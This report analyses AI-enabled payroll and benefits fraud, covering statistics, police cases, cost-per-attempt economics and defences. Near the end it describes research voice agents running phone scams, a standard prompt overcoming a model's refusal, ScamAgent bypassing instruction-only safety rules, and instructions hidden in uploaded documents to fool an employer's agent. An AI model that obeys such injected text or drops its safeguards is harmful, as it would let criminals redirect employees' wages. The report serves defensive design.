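Pindrop reports that AI fraud grew by 1,210% in a year but gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 10 calls to 131 or from 10,000 to 131,000. It found that fraud without AI grew by 195% over the same year. Suppose a call centre had 1,000 fraudulent calls in the first year, 10 of them with AI. At Pindrop's rates, it would have 131 with AI the next year and about 2,920 without. AI calls would have grown much faster, but calls without AI would account for about 1,930 of the 2,050 extra calls. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* (2026) repeated both growth rates without a starting number.

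In 2025, Pindrop forecast that deepfake-related fraud would grow by 162% that year. It later reported 1,210% growth in AI fraud, so either the forecast was far too low or the company had begun to measure something else.

Surveys of companies disagree as well. In the survey of 85 people at American financial institutions that Wilson describes, 25% (about 21 people) reported a suspected or confirmed deepfake incident, and another 21% didn't know whether criminals had targeted their institution. In a survey by Banking Dive and Modulate, a voice technology company, 74% of organisations reported a deepfake or voice-cloning incident, according to Treasury News Network's *AI-driven voice fraud poses a multimillion-dollar risk to organizations*. That survey covered retailers and insurers as well as banks, and its respondents worked in fraud, risk, IT and customer service. Neither result shows how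 often these incidents happen, because a company with one incident counts the same as one with a thousand.

Jagtiani and colleagues support their warning about AI fraud with a survey finding that 79% of institutions faced payments fraud in 2024. The survey covered attempted or actual payments fraud of any kind, so the figure doesn't show how common AI fraud is.

### What the police recorded

In June 2024, a Hong Kong legislator asked about a study that had reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams there in the first quarter of the year. The security secretary replied in the government's *LCQ9* that police had kept separate statistics since 2023 and had recorded three cases up to the end of May 2024. Only one of them, the Arup theft, was reported to police in that first quarter. Both figures could be accurate, because the study may have counted failed attempts to pass online identity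 checks, which companies rarely report to police.

The latest of the three cases closely resembles the Arup case. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief financial officer in Britain, joined a video meeting of nearly half an hour, and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police believe the criminal played altered public videos. The evidence grade is "confirmed by police".

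Fraud in general has not risen sharply in the places that publish totals. Hong Kong had 43,212 fraud cases in 2025, 2.9% fewer than in 2024, and losses fell by 11.3%, according to the Hong Kong Police's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Technology crimes there fell by 13.9% in the first five months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to figures given to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). In Britain, cases in which criminals tricked someone into making a payment fell by 20% in 2024 and the losses fell by 2%, Jagtiani and colleagues report. In the United States, losses from business email compromise in 2025 were 10% higher than in 2024 but only 3% higher than in 2023.

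These totals combine many kinds of fraud, so a small category could grow quickly without changing them much. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that, by 2025, AI had already multiplied the amount stolen.

### What an AI agent could take over

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. A criminal's agent might choose an employee, phone the help desk, answer its questions, log in and report back when finished. By comparison, a voice clone only changes how a caller sounds, and a chatbot that drafts an email leaves a person to send it and handle the reply.

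The table divides a theft into six stages.

| Stage | Automated in documented crime | Shown only in experiments | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | partly, according to police in Hong Kong | sorting and profiling hundreds of named people | deciding which kind of fraud to attempt |
| Gathering facts | bots that test stolen details on phone lines | personal emails built from social media profiles | reading a stolen mailbox with a purpose |
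| Making contact | mass emails, adverts for fake login pages | AI-written emails that work as well as professionals' | little |
| Holding a conversation | text chats in investment fraud | full phone calls by voice agents | most known calls to help desks and finance staff |
| Using the access | little that anyone has documented | logging in and making a transfer during a call | most known changes to wage accounts |
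| Moving the money | rapid onward transfers, probably in part | little | owners of the receiving accounts |

An AI system could search through thousands of employees for high earners or people about to get an exit package. Hong Kong's technology crime losses rose by 18% in the first seven months of 2025, although the number of cases fell. Kong, in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses*, links this to criminals using AI to find high-value victims. The higher average loss per case fits that explanation, but criminals can also look for richer victims without AI.

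The best example of automated fact-gathering concerns benefits. Pindrop reports that an American healthcare provider had received more than 15,000 fraudulent bot calls since the summer of 2025, and that bots made up over half of its fraud. The bots used automated phone menus to check stolen Social Security numbers, birth dates and balances. Criminals then used this information to try to deceive the provider's staff and, in some cases, reached health savings accounts. Pindrop puts the "account exposure" at over $40 million, which is presumably the money in the accounts at risk rather than money stolen. The case rests on a vendor's account of an unnamed customer, so the closest evidence grade is "reported by unnamed sources".

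These bots may be quite simple. Pindrop's researchers heard commands that seemed to follow a program, with background noise like that of a call centre, and no traces of synthetic speech. That sounds more like people running dialling software than like AI agents that can hold a conversation.

Criminals automated the first contact long ago, by email and with adverts. In *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Employee Self-Service Websites to Steal Victim Information and Funds* (2025), the FBI warned that criminals buy search engine adverts for fake versions of the sites where employees manage their pay. AI improves the wording of these messages. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test on 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails by communications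 professionals. Storm-2657 also targeted university staff with internal emails, which it sent from colleagues' real accounts.

Personal details may make such emails more convincing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) generated emails from people's public social media data and had volunteers rate how suspicious they seemed compared with real phishing emails and harmless ones. The study did not send the emails to the people they described because that would have raised serious ethical problems, so the ratings do not show whether a payroll clerk would act on one.

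### Conversations by machine

The FBI says investment fraudsters often use AI to generate thousands of different conversations with potential victims. These conversations are mostly written, so a criminal can take a minute to reply. A criminal who phones a help desk has much less time to answer.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes an early experiment in which voice agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted five kinds of phone scam, five times each. Nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. In one of the five bank transfer attempts, the agent got the victim's login details and a security code, then moved money between real accounts during the call. The successful calls cost less than $0.75 on average in model fees.

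The victim was a researcher who played a gullible person and handed over whatever the agent asked for. The result shows that an agent could carry out the steps, but not that it could persuade anyone. Many of the failures came from misheard passwords and usernames. Speech recognition and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so a current agent would probably do far better than 36% with the same victim.

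A later experiment by Bhatti and colleagues tested persuasion using ViKing, an automated system that combines a language model, synthetic speech and a phone connection. ViKing got sensitive information out of 52% of participants, according to Pindrop, and out of 33% of those whom the researchers had warned that such bots were common. People in an experiment may be more willing to share information than employees whose jobs are at stake.

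Criminals still hire people to make calls. The alliance that recruited women to phone help desks offered at least $500 a call, hundreds of times what a call by an AI agent cost in the 2024 experiment. The Manhattan prosecutors describe a man posing as lawyers using a handwritten script. The FBI says that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia use trafficked people as forced labour for investment fraud, and that its joint operations with Indian police against fraudulent call centres led to about 175 arrests in 2025. Perhaps automated callers are not yet reliable enough when a single mistake alerts a company's security team. Criminals may also be slow to change a method that works, in which case a switch to automated callers could come quickly.

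### Accounts to receive the money

Every payroll or benefit theft needs an account to receive the money, or an address if the plan pays by cheque. The money in the Arup theft went to five local bank accounts, and the redirected wages the FBI counted in 2018 and 2019 generally went to prepaid cards. Someone has to open an account, sell access to one, or be tricked into lending one, as happened to the fraud victim whose account received the Missouri home buyer's money.

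AI can also help criminals pass identity checks. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. A criminal who can pass a lender's selfie check can probably pass some banks' checks as well. But the scheme took a lot of labour for the money involved. According to the Hong Kong government, the group's applications over about ten months involved HK$200,000, which is about HK$22,000 (less than US$3,000) per person if split evenly.

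### What one attempt earns

A simple formula shows where cheap agents would matter most:

profit per attempt = chance of success × amount stolen × share kept − cost of the attempt

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has published the success rate of payroll fraud. The $123,000 is the average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| Attempt | Chance of success | Amount | Share kept | Cost | Profit per attempt |
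|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person asks to redirect a paycheck | 0.5% | $3,000 | half | $20 | −$12.50 |
| An AI agent does the same | 0.5% | $3,000 | half | $1 | $6.50 |
| An AI agent, but the employer's controls cut success tenfold | 0.05% | $3,000 | half | $1 | −$0.25 |
| An AI agent, but banks stop most of the money | 0.5% | $3,000 | one tenth | $1 | $0.50 |
| A person poses as an executive | 0.5% | $123,000 | half | $20 | $287.50 |
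| An AI agent poses as an executive | 0.5% | $123,000 | half | $1 | $306.50 |

Cheaper calls turn the theft of a single paycheck from a loss into a profit, but they add only about 7% to the profit from impersonating an executive, which already pays well with human callers. If AI agents change payroll and benefits fraud, the change should therefore appear first in small thefts that used to be unprofitable.

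If each successful fraud brought in $7,904, the average in the 2018–19 complaints, a human caller's $20 attempt would lose only 24 cents on average. A slightly higher success rate would then make human callers profitable too.

The same figures may explain why deepfakes appear mainly in executive fraud. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a Europol finding that criminals are willing to pay $16,000 for a custom deepfake. A thief who keeps $1,500 from each stolen paycheck would need eleven thefts to cover that, while the average theft by business email compromise would cover it almost four times over.

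An employer can make the third row true by calling the employee to confirm the request. The call goes to the real employee whether the request came from a person or an AI agent. A criminal can sometimes persuade a phone company to move the employee's number to his own phone. The FBI received 971 complaints about this in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2023. Moving the number raises the criminal's cost for each employee targeted, which is a problem for a fraud that depends on cheap attempts.

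The formula leaves out the cost of the receiving account. If the person who lends the account wants $1,000 for each paycheck, the agent's profit falls from $6.50 to $1.50 per attempt, and at $1,300 it falls to zero. Cheaper calls can't remove this cost, because the thief pays it for every success. More thefts also require more accounts. A million attempts at a 0.5% success rate would produce 5,000 stolen paychecks, and if banks watched for several people's wages arriving in one account, the thief might need thousands of accounts.

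Cheap probing could help the criminals, however. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that one employer in 100 makes no callbacks and falls for half of all requests, while the other 99 fall for none. Trying all 100 with $20 human calls would cost $2,000 and bring in $750 on average. If a bot could find the careless employer for 10 cents a try, the criminal would spend $10 on probing and $20 on one human call, for an average profit of $720. The bots and call-centre noise at Pindrop's healthcare customer would fit this pattern. Employers should therefore avoid revealing their checks to anonymous callers, and treat a run of odd questions about procedure as a warning.

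### When an AI agent answers the call

Employers and recordkeepers can also use AI agents to answer questions about pay, take benefit requests or help locked-out staff. These agents have advantages over the worker who allegedly gave out passwords at Clorox, because they don't get tired or embarrassed and employers don't need to time their calls.

A caller can try to persuade an employer's AI agent to break its rules. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the model sometimes refused to handle login details, but a standard prompt overcame the refusal. Bhatti and colleagues describe ScamAgent, a research system that also bypassed safety rules that existed only in a model's instructions. Criminals could use the same weakness against an employer's agent. If only an instruction such as "never change bank details without a callback" protects wages, a caller just needs to find wording that makes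 the agent disregard it. The caller may also hide instructions for the agent in an uploaded document, such as a void cheque.

The payroll or benefits software should therefore enforce the rule, so that an agent that has been fooled still can't break it. One way to divide the work is:

| Request | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|
| When is payday? How do I enrol? | answer anyone |
| What is my balance? | answer after a secure login |
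| Change my bank account, phone number or address | record the request and start the callback and the notices |
| Reset my login | pass the caller to the help desk's checks |
| Pay out my account | record the request, with no power to release money |
| Skip the waiting period | refuse and pass the request to a named person |

The agent should also not confirm whether a fact is right. If it replies "that number doesn't match," a criminal with a list of stolen Social Security numbers can use it to find out which ones are correct. It is better to give the same reply to right and wrong answers and send the next step to the contact details on file. The system should also limit the number of tries per account, since an agent that answers a thousand calls at once lets criminals make many guesses at the same time.

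One fault in an agent can affect every employer that uses it. Two help desk workers may react differently to the same story, but copies of one agent will often make the same mistake until the vendor fixes it. Different models can also fail together if they share assumptions. Jagtiani and colleagues give the example of Zillow, an American property company that in 2021 used several models to value, buy and resell homes. The models shared assumptions and all overestimated prices when the market slowed, which contributed to a yearly loss of $881 million. The paper warns that payment scoring, voice checks and anomaly detection could also fail together, and recommends sending a case to a person when the systems disagree. That rule doesn't help if the systems all make the same mistake, but a callback still might.

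AI may be safer as an assistant to fraud investigators, who can check what it tells them. The same paper imagines a regional bank with 800 alerts a day, nine in ten of them false. If an AI assistant halved the number of alerts that needed manual review and cut the time for each from 15 minutes to nine, the daily work would fall from 200 hours to 60. However, the source for the halving concerns the volume of security logs, not fraud alerts. Before relying on an assistant to save this much time, a bank should test whether it closes any alerts about real thefts.

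### Honest employees with agents of their own

Some calls that use synthetic voices are legitimate. Pindrop notes that healthcare providers may use AI agents for routine tasks such as checking a patient's insurance, and that members may use AI to translate during a call. Refusing every synthetic voice would shut these people out, and detection software doesn't show whether the person behind the voice is honest.

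Suppose an employee changes banks and asks her AI assistant to move everything to the new account. The assistant logs in to the payroll site, or phones HR with her employee number and her permission. This looks much like an attack to the payroll clerk, because a machine with a lot of information about the employee is requesting a change to where her wages go.

The clerk doesn't need to decide whose agent it is. The agent can fill in the form, but the employee has to confirm the change herself, with her security key or on a callback to her old number. This takes a few minutes, perhaps once every few years. An employer can safely let her agent do much more on its own for low-risk tasks, such as downloading payslips or booking leave, if the HR system gives the agent a separate login with fewer rights. The employer can then cancel the agent's access without locking her out.

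Sharing her own login with the agent is riskier. A criminal who takes over the agent may then have both her email and her payroll account. An email she never reads could also contain instructions that the agent mistakes for hers. A rule that only the employee can confirm a new deposit account, using a security key she has to touch, protects her wages even then.

### Will there be many more?

AI agents could make these frauds grow rapidly. In the 2024 experiment, a completed call cost less than a dollar, and models have since become much better at speech and multi-step tasks. Written contact is already cheap, and ViKing suggests that automated callers can persuade people. Many small employers have never heard of a callback rule, and each has at least a few paychecks that could be stolen. Official counts would be slow to show this growth because victims often don't know that they spoke to a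 machine.

Faster fraud may add to the problem. Jagtiani and colleagues cite estimates that some impersonations of executives lead to a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of the first contact, compared with two or three days for older wire fraud. They conclude that delay is now the most valuable defence. Speed helps less in stealing wages, because a thief who changes an employee's bank details in ten seconds still has to wait for payday. A hold also gives the employee just as long to object, however fast the thief's software is.

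The argument for slower growth is that, after the deception, criminals still need accounts to receive the money. The account owners want a share, attract attention from banks and get arrested. Police can freeze an account after the first victim reports it, which is how the Oregon city got its $6 million transfer recalled. In Britain, payment fraud fell in 2024, when voice cloning was already cheap, and Jagtiani and colleagues credit the fall partly to banks that step in before the money leaves.

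Criminals' need for accounts to receive the money is likely to limit the amount stolen more than the number of attempts. Employers will therefore probably receive many more false requests, especially for single paychecks and small benefit balances, while losses rise more slowly. That could change if criminals learn to open accounts with fake faces as easily as they can make calls. Some have already tried something similar in the Hong Kong loan applications. Banks' identity checks may therefore affect future payroll fraud as much as anything payroll offices do.

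The FBI's report on 2026 should allow the first year-over-year comparison of AI-related complaints, because the bureau did not apply the label before 2025. A rise in complaints alone would be weak evidence that these frauds are becoming more common, since people who have read about cloned voices are more likely to mention AI when they complain. Losses would be more informative, especially if the FBI again counted payroll redirection separately, as it did in 2019.
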